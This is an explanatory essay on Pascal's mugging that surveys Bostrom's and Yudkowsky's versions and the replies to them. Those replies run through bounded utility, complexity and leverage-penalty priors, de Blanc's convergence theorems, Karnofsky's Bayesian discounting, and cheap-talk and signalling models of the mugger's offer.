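# Is It Rational to Refuse Tiny Chances of Vast Rewards? Belief, Bounded Utility and the Incentives of the Person Making the Offer

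## The offer and the possible reasons to refuse it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how one ought to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something small, such as a wallet, and claims that something enormous depends on the answer. The claim is almost certainly false, but the stranger can name any stake, and a large enough stake multiplied by even a tiny chance that the claim is true exceeds the value of the wallet. The standard theory of rational choice therefore seems to favour handing it over. Many people feel sure that one should refuse, but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes refusing rational.

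### Two versions of the story

The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring double its contents to his house tomorrow. Pascal declines this, and then an offer of ten times the contents. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at those odds would return on average twice what Pascal gives up. Pascal still refuses, and he has a good reason. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks a stranger in an alley is much less likely to bring back 20,000 livres than 100, so his odds for the smaller promise do not apply to the larger one.

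The mugger gets around this in two ways. He stops offering money, which he may not have, and claims to have magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of happy life. Before he names a reward, he also asks for Pascal's credence (the probability Pascal assigns to a claim) that he has these powers and will use them to deliver on any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion to the mugger having the powers, and one in 10 quadrillion to his having them and delivering. Because Pascal has given one number for every possible promise, he can no longer assign a smaller probability to a bigger promise.

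The rest is multiplication. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, which the mugger calls 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) happy days would be an even bargain. The mugger says that he feels generous and promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸):

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils

The mugger uses this surplus of "nearly 100 Utils" to persuade Pascal, who admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

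The name and the problem are older than Bostrom's dialogue. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a threat instead of a promise in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each extra arrow in this notation repeats the operation before it: 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3^27 or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes tall, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky remarks that if 3^^^^3 is multiplied by a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1, the result is still pretty much 3^^^^3.

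Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would calculate such products literally, using prior probabilities based on the complexity of each hypothesis, and would have no instinct to dismiss the demand as absurd. His own instinct to refuse was firm, and he wrote that he would "sooner question [his] grasp of 'rationality'" than pay because paying seemed rational. But he had no satisfactory account of why the instinct was right.

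### Expected utility

The mugger's sum is an expected utility calculation. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Expected utility theory requires an agent to choose an act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. If you take the umbrella, you end up dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. If you leave it at home, you get 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and you should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order of the outcomes would be the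 same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the decision depends on the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

Utility differs from the amount of a good, such as money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not, because the more ducats a person has, the less an extra one is worth to him.

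Utility can also differ from value. Value is how good an outcome is, while utility is the number that, weighted by probability, determines how an agent ranks gambles. Suppose every happy day is as good as any other, so that 300 days are exactly three times as good as 100. A cautious agent can accept this and still prefer 100 days for certain to an even chance of 300 days or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 days against 100. But if the agent's utility is the square root of the number of days, the certain 100 days have a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of only about 8.7. For Bostrom's Pascal, utility and value coincide, because he counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000 and does not believe in risk aversion.

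He also recognises no upper limit on utility. A utility function is unbounded if, for any number you pick, some possible outcome has a greater utility. Every outcome can still have finite utility, just as every whole number is finite although the whole numbers have no upper limit. A function can also be unbounded below, which is what matters for threats.

### Why this is not Pascal's wager

The historical Pascal argued that a person should wager on God because, if God exists, the reward is infinite, and an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Many criticisms of the argument target that infinity. Hájek and Jackson describe one problem in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Suppose you toss a coin to decide whether to wager on God. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright, and so does a plan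 to wager only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer wagering outright. The classical axioms of expected utility theory also exclude infinite utilities. Yudkowsky adds the old reply that for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who rewards the opposite, and that infinite rewards on both sides are easy to cancel against each other.

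Bostrom's Pascal tries to refuse by confessing doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that "my powers are strictly finite". Every quantity in the offer is therefore finite, so half the chance of the reward is worth half as much, and two equally huge stakes on opposite sides cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Pascal's wager also has finite versions, which closely resemble the mugging. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal's potential audience is finite, so someone in it has the lowest positive credence in God, and a finite reward large enough to make the wager worthwhile for that person would also be enough for everyone else with positive credence.

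### What the case for paying assumes

The conclusion that Pascal should pay rests on four assumptions:

1. His credence that the mugger will deliver is above zero, and it does not fall as fast as the promise grows.
2. His utility function is unbounded.
3. He ought to maximise expected utility.
4. He may treat the offer as an isolated event, so that paying has no consequences except the loss of the wallet and the chance of the reward.

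The second half of the assumption about credence matters because Pascal gains in expectation only if p(x) × x exceeds the price of 1, where p(x) is the probability that the mugger will deliver x utils after promising them. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) includes a sequel in which Pascal gives a formula instead of a single probability for all promises. Under this formula, the chance of receiving x promised days is 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The product of that chance and x stays below a millionth of a day, however large x becomes. The mugger in the sequel has further tricks, but the formula shows that a positive credence does not by itself commit Pascal to paying.

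The case for paying depends on how much paying changes the probability of the deaths. An early commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked why withholding the five dollars should make the deaths more likely rather than less. If it does neither, the expected deaths are the same whether one pays or refuses, so they give no reason to pay. Another commenter gave the natural answer, that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, even a slight difference in probability is enough to favor paying.

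Pascal can also refuse by denying that utility is unbounded. He can keep his credence of one in 10 quadrillion but hold that no outcome could be worth more than, say, a million utils to him. At those odds, even the best possible reward has an expected value of a ten-billionth of a util, and the wallet is worth 1 util. Or he can keep both the credence and the unbounded utilities and reject the rule for combining them. On one such view, small-probability discounting, an agent treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. If Pascal's credence is below the threshold, the promised reward gives him no reason to pay, however large it is.

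The assumption that the offer is an isolated event gets less attention, because the dialogue ends when the wallet changes hands. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him of a gang of muggers who prey on people with unbounded utility functions. They ask each victim for a utility function and a credence, then offer enough happy life to give paying the higher expected utility. Pascal is delighted, because he expects another surplus tomorrow.

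Paying one mugger may attract others, but this harms Pascal only if paying them is a bad bargain, and by his own calculations each payment is an excellent one. The prospect of losing his wallet again is therefore not enough to justify refusing. Anyone who refuses because of future offers has to explain why those offers will be worse than they look, or how Pascal could make better use of what he would hand over.

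### Epistemic, evaluative and strategic reasons

These denials fall into three groups. An epistemic reason to refuse concerns how likely the promise is to be kept. For example, you walk past a man selling gold watches on the pavement because you doubt that they are gold. You would happily buy a gold watch at that price, and you do not care who sees you buy one. Pascal gives this kind of reason in his early answer about the 20,000 livres.

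An evaluative reason for refusing comes from how the agent values outcomes or weighs small probabilities, taking the credence as given. If a baker offers you a hundred loaves for the price of three, you might believe the offer and still refuse because you can eat only one loaf before the rest go stale. Bounded utility provides a similar reason, since additional reward eventually adds little value. Small-probability discounting is also an evaluative reason, but it lowers the weight the agent gives to the chance of winning rather than the value of the prize.

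One strategic reason to refuse is that a policy of paying or refusing changes what other people do. A parent may refuse to buy sweets for a child screaming at the checkout because, although the sweets cost little and would certainly quiet the child for a while, they would also teach the child to scream next time. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post raised this objection to the mugging: if tiny chances of huge harms can govern my decisions, anyone can "yank my chain" by naming a big enough number, and word will get around. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* used the same point to distinguish the mugging from the wager. (Fanaticism is the thesis that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is so good that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good.) The contributor argued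 that the mugging arises only if another agent acts strategically to get what it wants, so a maximiser who took better account of strategic interaction could probably avoid it, but called this speculation and had no concrete proposal.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's survey of rival theories, divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule that combines them. This division helps to show how much of the theory each kind of refusal gives up. An epistemic refuser keeps the whole theory and disputes one probability. An evaluative refuser changes either the utility function, which the theory allows, or the rule, which it does not. A strategic refuser can keep all three and objects only that the mugger has left some consequences out of the calculation.

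To tell the three kinds of reason apart, suppose that Pascal accepts the figure of one in 10 quadrillion, and that nobody will ever learn what he did or make him such an offer again. If he still refuses, his reason is evaluative. One kind of reason can also strengthen another. A man with a reputation for paying attracts liars, which gives him grounds to believe the next stranger less.

### Permitted or required

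Refusing is permitted if a person who keeps the wallet makes no mistake, and required if a person who hands it over makes one. On Bostrom's final numbers, expected utility theory requires Pascal to hand over the wallet. At the mugger's earlier figure of 10 quadrillion days, the expected gain is exactly zero, so the theory permits either choice.

A defender of refusal may want to show only that refusing is permitted, not that it is required. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two people who ask for your pocket change. One is a shifty man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. The other is a warlord who promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second, and argues that a rational agent may ignore outlandish possibilities but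 not merely improbable ones. Kaczmarek admits to having no conclusive argument either for this permission or for the stronger claim that acting on outlandish possibilities is prohibited, but leans towards letting people gamble on them if they wish.

Epistemic reasons for refusing often apply even to people who maximise expected utility. If the evidence makes the promise worth less than the wallet, they make a mistake by their own standard if they pay. A person whose utilities have a low enough upper bound is also required to refuse, but it remains open whether rationality requires that person's utilities to be bounded at all.

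## Belief that falls as the promise grows

Let p(x) again be Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep a promise of x days. His doubts about the mugger justify refusing every possible offer only if p(x) × x stays below the one happy day he would give up by accepting, however large x becomes.

A low credence does not guarantee this, even if it falls as the promise grows. Suppose p(x) is 1 / (1,000 × √x). It shrinks towards zero, but x × p(x) is √x / 1,000, so any promise of more than a million days is worth more than the wallet. If p(x) is k/x for some constant k, the product is k for every promise, and the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. If p(x) falls faster than 1/x, bigger promises are worth less than smaller ones.

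The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares these three rates and favors the middle one. It argues that if credence falls faster than the promise grows, a mugger who cannot get $20 at once can collect the same total by asking for a penny 2,000 times, with a small promise each time. Paying these pennies is not obviously a mistake, because a stranger is more likely to keep a small promise than a large one, and the victim can stop when the first few promises come to nothing.

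### Naming the number second

Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply printed directly after Bostrom's dialogue in *Analysis*, opens with the Very Simple Game. You name a number, then I name one, and I win if mine is higher. Few people would play if they had to go first. In a second version, you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because m × 1/n is greater than 1 only when m is greater than n. Bostrom's mugger wins because he gets Pascal to go first.

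Baumann replies that Pascal should not have given a single probability, because it is extremely implausible that the chance of receiving a reward is the same whatever its size. Ten days should seem likelier than a thousand, and a thousand likelier than a quadrillion.

An anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), objects that the mugger would use the same magic for any amount. If he can add a thousand days to a life, perhaps he can add a quadrillion just as easily, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether the magic exists and not on how many days the mugger offers. A commenter answered that the content of the promise matters. Someone might put the chance that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises at one in 10³⁰, and still give him an 80% chance of managing an easy card trick.

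The card trick shows that credence can be higher for modest promises, but Pascal needs it to be lower for extravagant ones. If he gives probability q to the mugger being able and willing to deliver any amount he promises, then his credence in each particular promise is at least q, and q × x eventually exceeds any price. For Baumann's reply to work, q has to drop when Pascal hears the number, which it can do because the number is new information. If q starts at Pascal's figure of 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 10¹⁸ days has to push it below 10⁻¹⁸. Pascal must therefore think that someone without the powers is more than a hundred times as likely to name that figure as someone with them. If the promise is ten times larger, he needs a factor of a thousand. Baumann is right that credence should fall as the promise grows, but Pascal also needs a reason for it to fall that fast.

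### A formula and the mugger's answer to it

In the sequel by Hiller and Hasan, Pascal simply chooses how fast his belief falls as the promise grows. He gives a promise of x days a probability of 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), which keeps the expected value of any single promise below a millionth of a day.

The mugger points out that Pascal does not yet know what the promise will be, so he has to average over the possibilities. Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of n days is 1/2ⁿ. The whole offer is then worth

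Σ n / (2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (n + 1,000))

with n running from 1 to infinity. The sum of n/2ⁿ is 2, and n + 1,000 is close to 1,000 for all the terms that matter, so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of a day. (The article prints 1 × 10⁻⁹.) Pascal keeps his wallet.

The mugger then introduces his Boss. Whenever he would promise n days, she will have 2ⁿ colleagues silently promise the same number, and he claims that each of them is as likely to deliver as he is. This multiplies every term by 2ⁿ and cancels the 2ⁿ underneath:

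Σ n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000))

These terms rise towards one millionth, so the sum of an endless series of them grows without limit. The first million or so add up to about one happy day. Pascal thinks the story about the Boss is crazy, so he divides every term by 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing by a constant does not stop the sum from growing without limit. He recognises the problem from the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with unlimited expected winnings.

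His next move is to change the formula to 1 / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)), which makes the sum converge again. The mugger calls this ad hoc. Pascal was content with the first formula until it favoured paying, and he admits that he has no reason for the second except to stop the sum from diverging. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal now sees four options, all bad:

1. If his credence never falls below some fixed positive number, the mugger can outbid it.
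2. If it falls in proportion to the reward, the colleagues make the sum diverge.
3. If he adopts a steeper formula each time the mugger improves the offer, he is fitting his beliefs to the answer he wants.
4. If he declines to state any credence, he has to explain why he can state credences about other things.

The charge against the third option is fair, but Pascal had less need to change his formula than he thought. The Boss's deal offers n × 2ⁿ days in total. If Pascal treats it as a single offer that the group will honour in full or not at all, he can apply his original formula to that total, and the deal is worth less than a millionth of a day for every n. He only has to deny that each colleague is as credible as the mugger was alone, which is easy because the colleagues are there only to multiply the reward.

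He still lacks a reason for the original formula. Hiller and Hasan stop looking for one and argue instead that equally unlikely rewards for refusing cancel out the mugger's. Anyone who wants to refuse because the promise is too unlikely needs a reason, other than wanting to keep the wallet, to think that credence should fall at least in proportion as the reward grows.

### Priors based on program length

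Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, assigns prior probabilities, the credences an agent has before it sees any evidence. Each hypothesis gets a prior of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely.

This prior works for promises that are merely very large. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a follow-up to his original post, considers a mugger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of the mugger's story would have to include the laws of the higher universe he comes from and his reasons for making the offer. If this takes more than 332 bits, the prior is below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the offer is worth less than one life. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days is too small a number to cause the problem he had in mind, since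 he would happily assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a random person having such powers.

A googolplex is 10 raised to the power of a googol. The description would need more than a googol bits to offset a promise of that size, but a few words can define the number, and a short program can compute it. Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits and the googolplex another 100. The prior is then 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³³¹. Multiplying a googolplex by this subtracts 331 from an exponent of 10¹⁰⁰, which makes no noticeable difference. The mugger can choose a number with a short description, even though most numbers of that size have immensely long ones.

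The difficulty is not confined to muggers. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that under priors of this kind the expected utility of an act is undefined if utility is unbounded. He models the environment as an unknown function that takes the agent's input and returns an output. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has observed.
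- Some computable formula sets a positive lower limit on each of those probabilities.
- Utility depends on the output and is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as great as that of some unbounded computable function.

The proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs produces. B is related to the fast-growing Busy Beaver function and exceeds every computable function for infinitely many n. De Blanc uses the programs that produce these outputs to construct a sequence of environments that fit all the agent's observations, where the nth environment has a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. The second assumption means that the probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than 1/q(n), for some computable function q. Since B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n, infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum have an absolute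 value of 1 or more, so the sum cannot converge.

Under these assumptions, keeping the wallet has no defined expected utility either, so the theory cannot rank the two acts, and it does not follow that Pascal should pay. A second paper, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility is computably unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. If it is unbounded only above, the expected utility is either undefined or infinite.

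De Blanc suggests several ways out and thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest. One could also exclude some computable environments, use a utility function that no program can compute, or let utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. He calls the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions perhaps the most questionable philosophically, since it is like caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on Pascal's mugging, the theorem should not be read as proof that an agent with unbounded utility must be inconsistent. The theorem also does not apply if a prior lowers the probability of each environment in proportion to what is at stake in it, because the probabilities then shrink too fast for any computable lower limit, which violates the second assumption.

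### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason for a prior of that kind in 2007, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. He suggested assuming that situations in which many people get hurt have a low correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky developed the idea under the name "leverage penalty". If one person's choice decides the fate of everyone else in a world of N people, then before you look at any evidence about who you are, the chance that you are that person is about 1/N. (Yudkowsky allows for shared responsibility, which raises the limit to 100/N.) Counting people in this way gives a reason for credence to fall in proportion to the promise.

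*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty is far too pessimistic about ordinary matters. If humanity lasts for centuries, action on global warming will affect billions or trillions of people, so we should start by giving ourselves a one in billions or trillions chance of making a difference. But this is only a starting point, and ordinary evidence can overcome a prior that small. Yudkowsky works through a more extreme case, in which the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He estimates that the eyes send the brain about a megabit every second, so a look around the room is enough, as long as beings elsewhere rarely have the same experience.

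The argument fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's. Bostrom's mugger promises extra days to Pascal himself, so there is no vast population in which Pascal would be the exception. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a causal network instead of counting people. In a life of 10¹⁸ days, few can be days on which all the others depend. It is less clear why Pascal should treat today as a random draw from days he will probably never live.

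### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky mainly worries that the penalty can make a belief impossible to acquire. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse because the prior probability that he can do it is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream. You still don't believe that he can save so many. You would need about a googol bits of evidence, far more than anyone could take in, and the chance that your neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls such a person Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the *Harry Potter* novels.

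A few days later a colleague at your physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, whose existence depends on what we do now. You therefore have to reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

The arithmetic uses Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the prior odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky puts the ratio for the torn sky at a billion to one or more. At exactly a billion to one, with a prior of 1/N, the results are:

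| Lives promised (N) | Credence before | Credence after | Expected lives saved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | about 99.9% | about 999,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | about 0.1% | about 1 billion |
| 1 googol | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹¹ | about 1 billion |
| 1 googolplex | 1 in a googolplex | 1 billion in a googolplex | about 1 billion |

The same evidence makes the smallest promise almost certain and leaves the largest almost as incredible as before. But the last column shows that a person with this prior should now pay. Yudkowsky points out that such a person would hand over the five dollars while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying. He finds this suspicious, but less stupid than ignoring the sky altogether.

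The same calculation shows that the leverage penalty alone does not justify refusing. Before the sky opens, the expected number of lives saved is one in every row, and one life for five dollars is an excellent bargain. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a penalty for complexity. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected number of lives saved drops to about 10⁻³⁰¹, and you should refuse. People can gather 1,000 bits of evidence, though not a googol bits, so a mugger with enough proof could still change your decision. Yudkowsky also expects the combined penalty to make expected utility sums converge.

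He would prefer to react to the torn sky by suspecting that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that his prior was badly wrong. If you assign a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meet evidence that favors it by 10¹⁰ to one, you should do the same instead of calmly settling on 10⁻⁹⁰.

The mugger can exploit this. Suppose you would give his claim a 1% chance if the sky tore open, and you now put the chance of the sky tearing open at 10⁻²⁰. By the rules of probability, your present credence in the claim must be at least the product of the two, 10⁻²², and 10⁻²² of a googolplex is still an enormous number of lives. The mugger makes a similar argument in Yudkowsky's dialogue, and Yudkowsky refuses anyway, accepting that he is being incoherent. He argues that a reasoner with limited computing power cannot work out everything its prior implies, so it may revise the prior when it sees such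 evidence, but not when someone merely asks it to imagine the evidence. He thought the combined penalty was the best available proposal but still called the problem wide open.

The muggle objection disputes the claim that a reasonable person's credence would really be 1/N, but it gives nobody a reason to pay a mugger who offers only his word. A defender of the penalty must either accept that no experience could make the largest promises credible or give up coherence, as Yudkowsky does.

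### Pulling large estimates back towards experience

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based his prior on past experience instead. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) starts from everyday cases such as beer ratings. BeerAdvocate scored each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored about 3.97, and one with a hundred scored about 4.88.

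Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action will do. Suppose experience suggests that the values of your actions follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action has a value of X, and the error in the estimate is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s. Bayes's theorem gives an adjusted value of

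X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 comes down to 5. If the error is 10, it comes down to about 0.1.

A mugger's claim to offer value X is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky sets the error equal to X. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, a claim of 100 about 0.01, and a claim of 3^^^3 practically nothing. A threat to harm one person should therefore carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred. On this account, Pascal does not need a special formula for muggers, because he treats the promise like any other badly supported estimate.

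However, this result depends on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has very thin tails, meaning that it gives extreme values very little probability. In Karnofsky's units, it puts the chance that an action has a value above 10 at about 10⁻²³, and above 100 at about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴. A person with this prior has almost ruled out enormous rewards before any mugger appears. A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped and centred on 0, but its tails are much thicker. If we use it as the prior and keep the error equal to X, the adjusted value settles near 0.95 as X grows, instead of falling towards zero. If the tails are thicker still, the adjusted value grows with X, and the mugger can win by raising his promise.

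Priors based on program length have very thick tails, because laws of physics that allow gigantic rewards need not take much longer to write down than laws that allow only small ones. Karnofsky's appeal to experience does not settle which shape of prior is right. Thousands of ratings show how much beers differ, but a lifetime of ordinary actions cannot show whether the chance of a value above 100 is one in a billion or 10⁻²¹⁷⁴. Karnofsky wrote that he trusted his intuitions more than the formal framework, and that he would probably keep rejecting literal expected value estimates even if the framework was flawed.

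## What the request itself reveals

The mugger claims unlimited powers, yet he asks Pascal for a wallet with 10 livres in it. Frauds often ask strangers for money, but Hiller and Hasan argue that a being who could create quadrillions of happy days would hardly bother with Pascal's wallet. The request is therefore evidence that the mugger has no powers, and Pascal has this evidence before he works out how likely a promise of x days is to be kept.

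This argument depends on the mugger's motives, not on Pascal's reputation. It would apply just as well if Pascal were certain he would never get such an offer again.

### Bayes's theorem and the wallet

Hiller and Hasan write out Bayes's theorem for the case. If "asks" means that the man claims to have powers and asks for the wallet, then

P(powers | asks) = P(asks | powers) × P(powers) / [P(asks | powers) × P(powers) + P(asks | no powers) × P(no powers)]

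They give no figures, so these are invented. Before the man speaks, Pascal gives him a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of having powers. One in a thousand ordinary strangers would try this trick in a dark alley, and one in a million beings with powers would make the same request. The numerator is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻²², the denominator is almost exactly 10⁻³, and Pascal's credence that the man has powers falls to 10⁻¹⁹ after the request.

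As Russell points out, a fall of that size turns a good deal into a bad one. The promise of 10¹⁸ days is now worth only a tenth of a day, which is less than the wallet is worth.

The result depends on the likelihood ratio, here one in a million divided by one in a thousand. Nobody knows how often a being with such powers would ask for a wallet, and very few ordinary thieves claim to come from the Seventh Dimension. If only one stranger in a billion would tell this story, the same request would make the powers a thousand times more likely. Hiller and Hasan rely on intuition when they put the ratio well below 1. Their intuition is reasonable, because the story is well suited to robbing someone who maximises expected utility, while a being with powers has easier ways to get 10 livres. Pascal would have firmer grounds for a low ratio if he knew about the gang in Russell's sequel, whose members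 use this story on people like him.

Pascal must also avoid counting the request twice. In Bostrom's paper, he states his credence after the man has asked for his wallet. If he had already taken the request into account when he chose that figure, he cannot divide it by a thousand for the same reason.

### Claims that cost nothing

The mugger also makes a promise, and economists have studied how much a listener can learn from such statements. They call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a company, Rayco, that wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will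 claim high ability in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between. In their model the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the listener can learn more when their preferences are more alike. Sally may want to exaggerate her ability a little, but she does not want to talk herself into a job she cannot do, so Rayco can believe a rough claim from her but not a precise one.

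The mugger has no such reason for restraint. Pascal can only pay or refuse, and every mugger wants him to pay. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that no equilibrium is informative in a game like this. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own.) If some form of words made Pascal more likely to pay, honest muggers and frauds would both use it, so he could not use it to tell them apart. The result is a babbling equilibrium, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one in which the speaker's message does not depend on the facts and the listener's response does not depend on the message.

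The same goes for the size of the promise. A fraud gets the same wallet whether he promises a thousand days or 10¹⁸, and he can promise either just as easily. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post suspected that even a mugger with real powers would exaggerate them and ask for ten dollars instead of five. Another replied that such a mugger wouldn't need to exaggerate, because the true number would already be more than enough. But a fraud could promise the same number without being able to deliver it.

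Such talk is not always empty. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) show in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that a speaker who wants the same thing whatever the truth can still gain some credibility by blurring the information that serves him. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so the buyer can believe him about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Pascal might likewise believe a mugger about which of two rewards he is more likely to deliver, but not about whether he will deliver either. Farrell and Rabin observe that real people lie less than game theory suggests they should, so if a few muggers tell the truth out of scruple, a promise contains a little information.

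If the promise is completely uninformative, Pascal's credence stays the same when he hears it. This helps him only if he had no reason to give the man his wallet beforehand. A commenter on the forum post *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* asked whether "a bunch of cheap and familiar statements" would change anyone's probabilities, and added that a person open to this kind of mugging could mug himself.

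### What would count as a signal

People can convince others through actions as well as words. In costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence studied, a person reveals a trait by doing something that people without it would not find worth copying. For example, an able worker might take a long course of education that a less able one would not attempt.

A mugger with real powers could easily do things that a fraud could not, such as giving Pascal one of the promised days in advance or correctly predicting fifty coin tosses. He could also take his fee out of the reward instead of asking for the wallet. If most beings with such powers would offer something of this kind, then a man who offers only his word gives Pascal another reason to doubt him.

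But Pascal can check only a small part of what the mugger claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Nobody could demonstrate the whole reward in advance, because 10¹⁸ days last nearly three quadrillion years. If the mugger supplies one happy day, Pascal still doesn't know whether he can supply the rest.

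The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game on similar grounds. He wrote that anyone who offers it is a liar, because no one has an unlimited bank. Hiller and Hasan reply that this does not answer the mugger's argument, which requires only a chance that he can pay. Pascal does not have to believe him, so the lack of a convincing signal does not settle whether Pascal should refuse.

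### How far the ratio has to fall

Suppose that the request and the missing demonstration together divide Pascal's credence by a million, from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻²². A promise of 10²⁴ days is then worth 100 happy days, as the promise of 10¹⁸ was before. The mugger can make up for any fixed factor by adding zeros to the promise. Russell's characters face the same problem when they try to correct for Pascal's mistakes in estimating small probabilities. The correction is always finite, so Pascal should still accept some extreme offers.

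To refuse every offer, Pascal therefore needs what Baumann's reply needed: a number that counts more heavily against the man the larger it is. If he has heard the request but not yet the number, and gives the man a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being genuine (able and willing to deliver whatever he promises), the likelihood ratio for a promise of x days must be below 10¹⁶/x:

| Days promised | Likelihood ratio must be below |
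|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 10⁸⁴ |

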